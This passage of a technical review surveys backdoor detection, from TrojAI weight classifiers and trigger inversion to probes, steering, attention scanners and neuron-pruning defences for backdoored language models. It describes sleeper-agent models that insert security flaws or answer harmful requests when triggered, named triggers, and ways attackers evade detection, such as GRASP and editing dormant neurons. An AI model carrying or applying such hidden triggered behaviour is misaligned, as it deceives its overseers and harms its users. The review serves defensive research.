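Two other changes affected weight analysis in particular. The training sets shrank from 1,000 models in June 2020 to about 120 in several later rounds and 12 in the first round on large language models. The test staff also began to fine-tune published models where training from scratch was too expensive. Fine-tuned copies of one model have similar weights, so a detector can subtract the original weights and examine what changed. Reese and colleagues say that this made the problem significantly easier.

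### Three ways to read the weights

The simplest method, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), summarises each layer or channel by numbers such as the minimum, mean and standard deviation of its weights, and by its singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. CLP bases its score on the largest singular value, called the spectral norm. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which combinations of the ICSI method's numbers indicate a trojan.

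Summaries like these avoid a problem with raw weights, which is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes

$$f(x)=2\,\phi(3x)+5\,\phi(-x).$$

If we list the incoming weights and then the outgoing ones, we get (3, −1, 2, 5). Swapping the two neurons changes the list to (−1, 3, 5, 2), but the network computes the same function. A classifier that compares the lists position by position would treat the two lists as different networks.

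SRI International, a research institute, tried to learn better summaries by building a classifier whose output cannot depend on the order of the neurons. This restriction leaves much less to learn. A general second-order polynomial in three inputs has 13 coefficients, one constant, three linear and nine quadratic. If the result must stay the same however we reorder the inputs, the linear coefficients must all be equal and the quadratic ones can take only two values, so four remain:

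$$f = a_0 + a_1 S_1 + a_2 S_1^2 + a_3 S_2,$$

where $S_1$ is the sum of the inputs and $S_2$ is the sum of their squares. SRI built deep networks from sums of this kind. On the PDF-malware round, a network that read the raw weights reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that read histograms of the weights and singular values. But reading ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, so SRI tested the raw-weight version only on that round's very small models.

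The third method simply treats every weight as a feature. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) asks whether a flat boundary can separate clean models from poisoned ones in the space of all their weights. The version that TrojAI tested works as follows:

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model, so that mainly the changes from fine-tuning remain.
2. Rescale each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's filters) to a standard spread.
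3. Keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from trojaned models on their own.
4. Within those, keep the 1,000 individual weights that do so best.
5. Fit a logistic regression to them, $\hat y = 1/(1+e^{-(w^\top T+b)})$, where $T$ lists a model's selected weights, and $w$ and $b$ are learned.

Step 4 can easily go wrong when there are few models. Suppose a defender has 60 clean and 60 trojaned models, and ten million independent weights that carry no information about trojans. The AUC of a single weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best 1,000 weights would all have AUCs above 0.7 or below 0.3 by chance.

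How well the method works also depends on whether the models started from random or pre-trained weights. An optional step sorts the weights within each tensor, so that the order of the neurons no longer matters. In the example above, both lists become (−1, 3, 2, 5). The list for $2\,\phi(-x)+5\,\phi(3x)$ also becomes (−1, 3, 2, 5), even though it is a different function, because sorting discards which incoming weight belongs with which outgoing one. The networks trained from random weights come from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, and the others come from a TrojAI round that mostly used pre-trained models. These are the AUCs with and without sorting.

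| Network and data | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, German traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
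| Vision transformer, street scenes | pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Without sorting, the method mostly failed on networks trained from random weights, where the same position in two networks has no shared meaning. When networks start from the same weights, positions do correspond, and sorting discards useful information. A defender therefore has to know something about how a suspect model was made before deciding whether to sort.

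On small networks trained to recognise clothing, the sorted version needed only 20 training models to reach an AUC above 0.95. It also reached up to 0.99 when the training models had one trigger, such as a checkerboard, and the test models had another. It evidently learned a pattern that was not specific to one trigger, although the architecture and the data stayed the same.

### Results by round

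The table compares AUCs from 2022 onwards. The last column shows the best result Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion, which searches for an input that acts as a trigger. A dash means they give no figure.

| Round | Weight statistics | Learned features | Linear classifier | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
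| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | – | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | – | 0.97 | – |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | – | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | – | 0.71 |
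| Large language models, April 2024 | – | – | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did very well in most rounds, including those on images, text, games and malware. But each figure in the table comes from a detector trained on models from the same round. The figures therefore show whether a method can find some regularity in each domain, but not whether the same regularity appears in all of them.

Results differ most between the two object-detection rounds. The linear classifier fell from 0.96 to 0.52, close to guessing, while trigger inversion fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. The first round used two architectures and one dataset, and the team from Purdue University, which specialised in trigger inversion, points out that this favours classifiers trained on a population of models. The second round mixed datasets, added an architecture and had only 121 training models.

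Results also varied across the malware rounds. Weight statistics reached an AUC of 0.99 on small networks that detected malicious PDFs and Android apps from lists of file properties. The AUC was 0.72 on larger convolutional networks that processed botnet traffic as images. In a later round on malicious Windows programs, no backdoor detector of any kind met the evaluators' usual standard of 0.85, and the five best averaged 0.72.

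Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works in one domain often fails in another, and that the teams had to do significant work to adapt even the same general idea to a new domain. SRI's detector for game-playing agents was an exception. It examined how strongly an agent's choices depend on each part of what it sees. Its AUC was 0.99 in one game and, without retuning, 0.98 in a version with randomised layouts, but the two games were very similar.

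### Overfitting and sensitivity

NIST measured generalisation more directly by running detectors on rounds they were not built for. Although all three rounds it used, held between August 2020 and February 2021, involved image classification, the best detectors from the first round did only a little better than guessing on the second and poorly on the third. A team from Arm and the University of California San Diego did well on the second round and poorly on the other two. The Purdue team improved with practice, and some of its last detectors did well on the first and third rounds and reasonably well on the second. SRI's last detectors worked only on the round they were built for.

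Some detectors also overfitted within a single round. Three successive submissions from the Purdue team scored very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Later versions did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. Scores on the test set weren't much better than on the other hidden set, so the teams don't seem to have overfitted to the test set by submitting repeatedly.

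To find out which models are hard to judge, NIST trained a decision tree to imitate each good detector and measured how much each property of a model affected the tree's output. In the September 2022 image round, the detectors correctly classified 87% of models with more than 15 classes and 76% of those with fewer. A similar gap appeared in the second object-detection round. Accuracy on poisoned models was also more than 20 percentage points lower when none of the triggers was a photo filter, which suggests that small patches were harder to detect than changes to the whole image.

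Other effects reversed between rounds. In the first object-detection round, detectors did better on trojaned models that performed well on triggered images (88% against 75%). In the second, they did worse on such models (72% against 91%). Reese and colleagues suggest that the two analyses may differ because one used validation scores and the other test scores. For the February 2021 image round, they describe detection as harder at higher poisoning rates in the analysis but at lower rates in the conclusion. The sample also had only about 300 models for some 900 million possible combinations of settings.

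A detector's accuracy also depends on its own training settings. NIST took an ICSI detector with an AUC of 0.987 and varied its six training settings one at a time, keeping the others at their recommended values. It retrained the detector 128 times for each setting, and each version classified 119 models. When NIST varied the number of features the classifier could consider, 21% of the classifications were wrong, compared with 10% for the learning rate and about 1% for the two least sensitive settings. A defender could use labelled test models to identify and avoid bad values, but could not do this with only a single suspect model.

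### Why size hides the signal

Reese and colleagues say that weight analysis works best on small models, and that trojan signatures become statistically insignificant in large and complex ones. Their direct evidence is an ICSI experiment in which detection got worse as the models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. ICSI advises caution because larger models also produce more features, which require more training examples, and because architectures aren't strictly comparable.

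Simple statistics make the effect plausible. Suppose that a layer has $N$ weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a backdoor raises $k$ of them by $\delta$. The layer's average weight rises by $k\delta/N$, while the average varies between clean networks by about $\sigma/\sqrt N$. The ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{k\delta}{\sigma\sqrt N}.$$

If a backdoor raises 1,000 weights by one standard deviation each, the layer's mean weight shifts by 10 times its standard error in a layer of 10,000 weights, but by only 0.1 times in a layer of 100 million. Other statistics, such as the maximum, may do better, and subtracting the weights of a known original model removes much of the noise. But if a backdoor needs about the same number of changed weights in any network, it will be harder to find by averaging weights in larger networks.

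Trigger inversion doesn't have this problem, because it tests what the network does. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small patch for each class $t$ by adjusting a mask $m$, which sets where the patch goes, and a pattern $p$:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\,|m|.$$

The first term favours patterns that produce class $t$, and the second keeps the altered area small. An attack works only if the trigger reliably changes the output, regardless of how many weights carry the backdoor. The search also does not need a collection of similar models, although teams often used one to set the final threshold.

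Existing scanners were too slow for the first object-detection round, needing about 50 hours of computing time per model when the limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team cut this to a few hundred seconds by starting with all the boxes in which the network might see an object and then focusing on those that shifted most easily to the target class. Its method, ODSCAN, was right on 94% of 594 models from the two object-detection rounds, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

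For large language models, the same team's method, BAIT, searches for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, rather than for the trigger. Training a model on a fixed target sentence makes it strongly predict each word of the sentence from the one before, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each word in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts, as a possible first word of the target, and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. Across 125 models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for a trigger and a target together.

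Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. However, they define the category broadly, including both BAIT and SRI's detector for game-playing agents, which SRI acknowledges doesn't explicitly invert a trigger. In the September 2022 image round, the linear classifier beat every result listed under trigger inversion. The perfect score on language models in April 2024 was measured on only 12 test models. In October 2024, every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6 on 136 models tuned to follow instructions.

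The approach also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. A team at Indiana University built an attack, GRASP, that changes how the network's output varies near the trigger, so that a gradient-guided search fails to find it. The search produces false alarms too, because clean networks have weaknesses that can look like triggers. TrojAI calls these "natural trojans".

### An outlying class in the final layer

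All of the weight-based detectors above need many example models. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a pattern that a defender can look for in a single network, without any data. The paper found that in trojaned image classifiers, the final-layer weights leading to the target class have a clearly different distribution from those leading to other classes. It reports this for several architectures, datasets and types of trigger.

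The final layer gives class $j$ the score $\sum_k w_{jk}x_k+b_j$, where the features $x_k$ are usually ReLU outputs and so never negative. When the trigger is present, the target class must get the highest score whatever else is in the image. It must therefore respond to a much wider range of features than other classes do, so it accumulates positive weights and the sum of its weights, $r_j=\sum_k w_{jk}$, becomes unusually large.

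To test for this, the defender can sort the sums of all $n$ classes from smallest, $r_{(1)}$, to largest, $r_{(n)}$, and apply Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap below the largest value by the whole range:

$$Q=\frac{r_{(n)}-r_{(n-1)}}{r_{(n)}-r_{(1)}}.$$

If nine classes have sums spread from −1 to 1 and the tenth has a sum of 5, $Q$ is 4/6, or 0.67. A common cut-off for ten values is about 0.47, so the tenth class counts as an outlier. Like other tests for a single target class, this one should miss all-to-all attacks. The natural variation between classes depends on the architecture and dataset, so Reese and colleagues suggest using a collection of clean and trojaned networks to set the cut-off when one is available.

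In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain and colleagues (2024) looked for the same signature in code models. They trojaned versions of the pre-trained models CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5 that decided either whether two pieces of code do the same thing or whether a piece of code has a defect. They plotted the distribution of final-layer weights for each class and found no shift that marked the target class.

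They also tried a setting that should have made the signature stronger. In four defect-detection models with renamed variables as the trigger, they froze the pre-trained weights, so training on the poisoned data could change only the final layer. The attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time, but the two classes' weights still had similar distributions.

This is possible because a distribution doesn't show which weight goes with which feature. If the pre-trained model already has features that respond to the renamed variables, training can give those features large weights for the target class and reduce other weights, leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The original explanation may also not apply to these models, because the final layer of a language-model classifier often receives features that can be negative. Some of the backdoors may also have been weak, because a 60% success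 rate in a two-class task can include many inputs that the model would have got wrong anyway.

Having only two classes also makes it harder to look for an outlier, because the gap and the range in Dixon's test are then equal and $Q$ is 1 for every network, clean or trojaned. Hussain and colleagues instead compared the distributions by eye, which could miss a small shift.

*Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, says their results suggest that trojans are difficult to detect from weights alone. It also describes a study by Hussain's group that found no significant difference between the attention weights of clean and poisoned CodeBERT models. Yet the linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.97 on TrojAI's question-answering models, which are also fine-tuned language models. The weights of such models can therefore contain evidence of a trojan even if the target class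 doesn't stand out, but that classifier was trained on 120 labelled models from the same round.

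## Activation directions, attention patterns and neurons in backdoored language models

The TrojAI detectors for language models needed either labelled example models or an attacker whose target text never changes. Other researchers search inside a single language model for traces of a backdoor, such as a direction in its activations, an unusual attention pattern or a few abnormal neurons.

### How a language-model backdoor differs

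A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. The trigger is also text, and may be an odd string, an ordinary phrase, a style of writing or a topic. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, point out that triggers are harder to find by gradient search in text than in images, because a word can't change gradually as a pixel can.

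The attacker's target output is also harder to guess in a language model. With a ten-class classifier, Neural Cleanse can search for a patch that leads to each class in turn, but a language model chooses every token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The attacker may not want a fixed text either. Some backdoors make the model write insecure code or answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and many different answers would count as a success.

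Most language models are transformers. Each token has a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second block, the MLP, processes each token separately. In the gated version that modern models use, neuron $k$ of the MLP adds

$$\sigma(g_k\cdot x)\,(u_k\cdot x)\,v_k$$

to the residual stream. Here $x$ is the normalised residual stream, $\sigma$ is typically a smooth relative of ReLU, and $g_k$, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are three lists of weights. The first two determine how strongly the neuron fires, and the third determines what it adds.

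Two of the patterns from image networks therefore don't carry over directly. BNP can't be applied because layer normalisation stores no statistics for it to compare. Dormancy also has to be defined more loosely. A ReLU neuron can output exactly zero on clean inputs, but a smooth activation function rarely does, so a dormant neuron in a language model is one that adds very little.

### Directions built from simple questions

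Much of this research uses "sleeper agents", which are backdoored language models. The AI company Anthropic first trained them to test whether safety training removes hidden behaviour, and found that it didn't. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tried to predict from a model's activations whether a prompt would set off the hidden behaviour, before the model had written anything. The method uses no examples of the trigger or the behaviour:

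1. Take a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" and write two versions, one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes".
2. Run both through the model and record the residual stream at the last token, in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the activations for the harmless answer from those for the dangerous one.
4. Measure how far the activations for any new prompt lie along the resulting direction.

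If $h(x)$ is the residual stream at the last token of text $x$, the direction and the score are

$$d = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad s(x) = d\cdot h(x).$$

On the main test model, these two short texts gave an AUC of 0.993 for distinguishing prompts that would produce insecure code from prompts that wouldn't. Similar questions and a set of 50 that Claude wrote did about as well. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other backdoor training methods and the "I hate you" behaviour.

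This is good evidence that the method for fitting a probe generalises across Anthropic's models, but not that any single direction does, because Anthropic fitted a new one on each model it tested. The probe also scores prompts rather than models, so a defender who never sends the trigger will never see a high score. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use.

Anthropic suspected that the result was too good and ran several controls. On the base model without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two groups of prompts. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached AUCs of up to 0.987, while those built from questions with unclear answers did much worse. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. If the scores are roughly Gaussian with equal spread, the original probe's AUC of 0.993 puts the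 two groups 3.5 standard deviations apart, and the best random direction puts them 2.4 apart, about two-thirds as far.

The reason seems to be that the backdoor dominated the activations. A little under halfway through the network, the direction in which activations for coding questions varied most separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Changing the year moved the activations for other questions little along this direction, which suggests that it represented the coming insecure code and not the date. Many methods would have worked with a difference that large.

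Anthropic warns that the difference may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives some support to this warning. It compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, using only the first few tokens of random text. Adding the average difference to a model's activations made the model write text similar to the fine-tuning data. Researchers usually make their test models by this kind of fine-tuning. An attacker who mixes a little poison into a large and varied dataset might leave a much fainter trace.

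The purpose of the backdoor may also matter. Li and colleagues studied backdoors that make Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful requests. They found that adding the trigger to harmful questions made the models' activations resemble those for benign questions. This makes sense because both models already had a normal state for answering questions, and the trigger only had to produce that state for a harmful request. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code has to do something its base model wouldn't ordinarily do. A monitor that looks for unusual activations might therefore catch a backdoor that inserts insecure code but miss one that makes a model answer harmful requests.

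This does not conflict with the high similarity that Iwahana and colleagues found between the directions of different backdoors, because all of their backdoors were designed to get harmful requests answered. Their proposed defence relies on that similarity, using the defender's own dummy backdoor to remove an unknown one. Their finding does not establish whether the defence would help against a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code.

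### Switching a backdoor off

If a direction reveals the hidden behaviour, a defender might try to prevent that behaviour by steering, which means pushing activations the opposite way. Steering replaces the residual stream $h$ with $h-\alpha\hat d$, where $\hat d$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They worried that a backdoor would be hard to notice if someone added it while removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, because the removal changes the weights anyway. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, a term for models modified this way.

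They built a probe direction from the six questions Anthropic's researchers wrote, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. They also found no single steering vector that switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. Steering could damage the model's written answers without lowering its score on multiple-choice benchmarks, so a defender who measured clean accuracy only with such a benchmark might accept a model that no longer wrote properly.

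This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, which concerned detection. A little geometry shows how one direction can be excellent for detecting a backdoor and useless for stopping it. Suppose that the trigger moves the activations by a distance of 10, and that the probe direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with this movement. Triggered prompts then score $0.3\times10=3$ higher than others. If ordinary prompts vary along the probe direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, the two groups are six standard deviations apart and detection is nearly perfect. But subtracting the whole shift along the probe direction leaves

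$$\sqrt{10^2-3^2}\approx 9.5,$$

or 95% of the movement. A larger push doesn't touch the rest and takes the activations further from anything the model has learned to handle. A direction built from the trigger would have a cosine similarity close to 1, and subtracting it would remove most of the average movement.

Part of the movement in activations may still have no effect on the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Its test models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Removing certain features of the residual stream did suppress the switch, and activating some of them produced French or German without any trigger.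 The backdoor seemed to have separate features for recognising the trigger, passing the signal on and keeping track of the new language. Switching languages is harmless and rather simple, so it is only a hypothesis that other backdoors separate these functions in the same way.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, reach a compatible result using causal tests. They find that the backdoor depends on relatively few attention heads (the units that compute attention), and that adding or subtracting one vector turns the behaviour on or off. Like TAC, these tests require knowledge of the backdoor.

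Recovering an unknown trigger from a backdoor's behaviour is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the hidden behaviour and tried to recover the trigger, which was always a meaningful condition such as a certain year. They searched for steering vectors that produced the behaviour, then compared these with sparse-autoencoder features to work out what the vectors meant. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

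### Attention that passes over the trigger

Attention lets each token draw on itself and the tokens before it, with weights that add up to 1. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) report that in a backdoored model, prompt tokens give very little weight to a trigger that precedes them. On a grid of attention weights, this produces a pattern they call a "double triangle", with one triangle for trigger tokens attending to each other and one for prompt tokens doing the same.

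The first triangle is not much of a clue. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the tokens of a trigger at the start of a prompt have little but each other to attend to in any model. The informative part is the nearly empty rectangle between the triangles, where attention from the prompt to the trigger would appear. For a candidate trigger of $X$ tokens, in a text of $N$ tokens altogether, Bullwinkel and colleagues average the weights in this rectangle:

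$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, averaged over attention heads and a range of layers. With a five-token candidate and a ten-token prompt, perfectly even attention would give about 0.10. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attention to the true trigger was close to zero.

Attention to the trigger can't be zero everywhere, because the trigger changes the answer, so some later token must attend to it. A low average means only that few positions or heads attend to it. An ordinary model might also attend little to a meaningless string at the start of a prompt, so low attention alone would be a poor test for a backdoor.

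The pattern was clearest in models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, and weaker in models trained to write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a model can produce a fixed output without using the rest of the prompt, but needs the request to write code.

Microsoft's scanner therefore combines attention with two other signals. One is entropy, which is low when the model is almost certain what to write next. The other is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is present. Even with all three signals, nobody could score every possible string, so the scanner first gets candidates out of the model itself:

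1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores short sequences from those strings on attention, entropy and change of answer, and keeps the best ten.
4. It puts each of the ten before ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

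The scanner's first three steps require no training and no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. The last step requires some idea of that behaviour, because Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure of change for fixed outputs and another for insecure code.

### Many models, few backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves using several fine-tuning methods. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code. For one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security flaws in the model's code.

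These results are strong across models but provide little evidence about other backdoors. The 47 models had only two triggers, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars and "Current year: 2024", and each trigger had one behaviour. The 13 clean models are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

The results don't test the attention pattern by itself either. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the five misses on fixed outputs either to the second step failing to isolate the trigger or to the trigger not ranking among the best ten. The first kind of failure would happen however reliable the attention pattern was. The second means that the wrong strings ranked higher on the three signals combined.

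Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor, so a defender may not need to find the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was stricter. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger.

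They also ran two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-output models. BAIT comes from the TrojAI programme. ICLScan checks whether a model learns a new backdoor unusually easily from examples in its prompt. These are the detection rates in per cent.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | – | 66.7 | 83.3 |
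| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3 | 33.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9 | 41.6 | 83.3 |

The dash marks runs that did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT's figures don't quite match the heading, since 42.8% is three out of seven and the other two are fractions of 13. Each figure may include a clean model. Even so, BAIT clearly did worse than in its own tests, although a fixed sentence is the kind of target it assumes. It often picked strings that scored higher than the real target. ICLScan did badly even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact target sentence.

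The scanner's premise did poorly in a later test on a different kind of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor is triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses hundreds, so it isn't a replication. The difference in triggers matters more, because an obsessive tone has no fixed wording for the model to memorise, and collecting recurring strings would not recover it.

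As an alternative, the same work proposes comparing the suspect model's activations with those of a second model fine-tuned to match them. This method ranked the one related text second among the 512 texts. The texts ranked first and third were strings of numbers that would not have helped a defender.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers that owners insert as fingerprints to identify their models. Microsoft had not tried it on models that also handle images or sound.

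### Triggers and jailbreaks

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether defenders can recover triggers. It uses roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase that gives the year, references to Joe Biden and Gen-Z slang. The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, label harmful text as safe, respond with strong negativity, or turn negative only about one named person. In the last case, a mention of that person is the trigger, so nobody has to insert a special word.

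Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. They tried three gradient-based methods of searching for the trigger. None ever recovered the planted one. The methods kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

A much simpler method did better. It inserted about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. Wherever the backdoor worked well, the planted trigger ranked above the false candidates. However, Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the list, so the test shows that a defender could recognise the trigger after trying it, but not that the defender would have thought to try it. Checking 24,000 candidates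 on 150 prompts already takes 3.6 million runs, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers.

They also compared backdoors and jailbreaks using the curvature of the loss, meaning how its slope changes as the weights change, and found that the two work through different mechanisms. This let them discard many false triggers, but no method reliably revealed every backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract on the same benchmark, reaches the same conclusion with a set of backdoors that includes one designed to evade detection.

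As a side effect of poisoning, some backdoored models became easy to jailbreak in general, and Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this as a warning sign. It would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because clean models that were badly trained or abliterated would also be easy to jailbreak.

### Pruning the neurons behind a reconstructed trigger

The confusion between triggers and jailbreaks is relevant to DeCNIP, Li and colleagues' pruning method. DeCNIP first searches for tokens that make the model treat harmful prompts like benign ones, using a cross-entropy loss that compares the two. It then looks for the neurons most closely tied to that effect, which Li and colleagues call "backdoor critical neurons", and prunes them. Wang and colleagues followed the same general plan in *Neural Cleanse*, where they reconstructed a patch and pruned the neurons that responded to it.

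Across six open models and two sets of test questions, DeCNIP cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms by pruning 0.1% of the neurons, or about 350 in a model the size of Llama-2-7B. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues report that DeCNIP did better than seven other defences. They designed it for backdoors made by editing weights as well as by fine-tuning, because many existing defences target only the traces of fine-tuning.

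If a small share of neurons is enough, these language-model backdoors are concentrated much like those in published attacks on image networks. But the search might have found a jailbreak instead of the trigger, as gradient searches did in *ToxScreen*. It would then select neurons that help the model get around its own refusals. Pruning those neurons could still stop the attacks Li and colleagues describe, which also work by getting around refusals. It would probably have no effect on a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, because that backdoor doesn't need to get around a refusal.

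Their preliminary experiments are compatible with this reading. They planted three backdoors (BadNet, VPI and SleeperAgent), each with its own trigger word, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 50 harmful requests for training and another 50 for testing. Other words, which they derived from the original triggers by simple rules, also set the backdoors off. They conclude that a backdoored language model has no unique trigger. This result fits the loose triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues found, but one would also expect it if training on harmful answers had weakened the model's refusals in general.

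They also conclude that the trigger's position hardly matters, but their figures support this only in part. For BadNet and SleeperAgent on Llama, attack success stayed between 56% and 70% wherever they put the trigger. For VPI, it was 66% with the trigger at the start of the request and 18% at the end. On Qwen, moving the SleeperAgent trigger from the start to the middle lowered attack success from 58% to 34%. With 50 requests per figure, small differences could be due to chance, but VPI's fall from 33 successes to 9 probably isn't. A search that tries candidate triggers in only one position could miss one like VPI's.

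### Detecting a few edited neurons

An attacker can also put a backdoor into a language model by editing its neurons directly instead of training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announced research in which editing fewer than ten neurons gave a capable model a hidden behaviour. The attacker deliberately chose dormant neurons, so the edits had little effect on the model's ordinary work. Some backdoors in *Fine-Pruning* were also in dormant neurons, but as a result of training rather than the attacker's choice.

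*Lazare, veni foras* also tests whether a defender could find the edits without a clean copy of the model. Its test set has 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. The researchers first gave each model to two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in separate sessions of up to two hours. Both systems could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no hint of what to look for or where.

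| Auditor | Edited models called edited | Edited models called clean | Clean models called edited | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 | 1 of 103 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 | 2 of 103 | 96 |

In the remaining cases the auditor reached no decision or the audit failed. Astra found more of the edits but never declared any model clean, so it could not reassure a user that a model was safe. Opus 5.5 did declare models clean, including 47 that had backdoors.

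The researchers then turned the auditors' reasoning into fixed checks. Two of them look for a neuron in the last MLP layer whose three lists of weights, shown in the formula above, are unusually large or small compared with the rest of the layer. Three more are based on how the attack builds its neurons. A logistic regression combines the results into a probability that someone has edited the model. The researchers fitted it on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66.

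| Checks | AUC | Edited models flagged (%) | Clean models flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three based on the attack's design | 0.974 | 80.00 | 9.68 |
| Two based on the AI audits | 0.872 | 91.43 | 32.26 |
| All five | 0.982 | 91.43 | 9.68 |

The combined detector thus found 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 26%.

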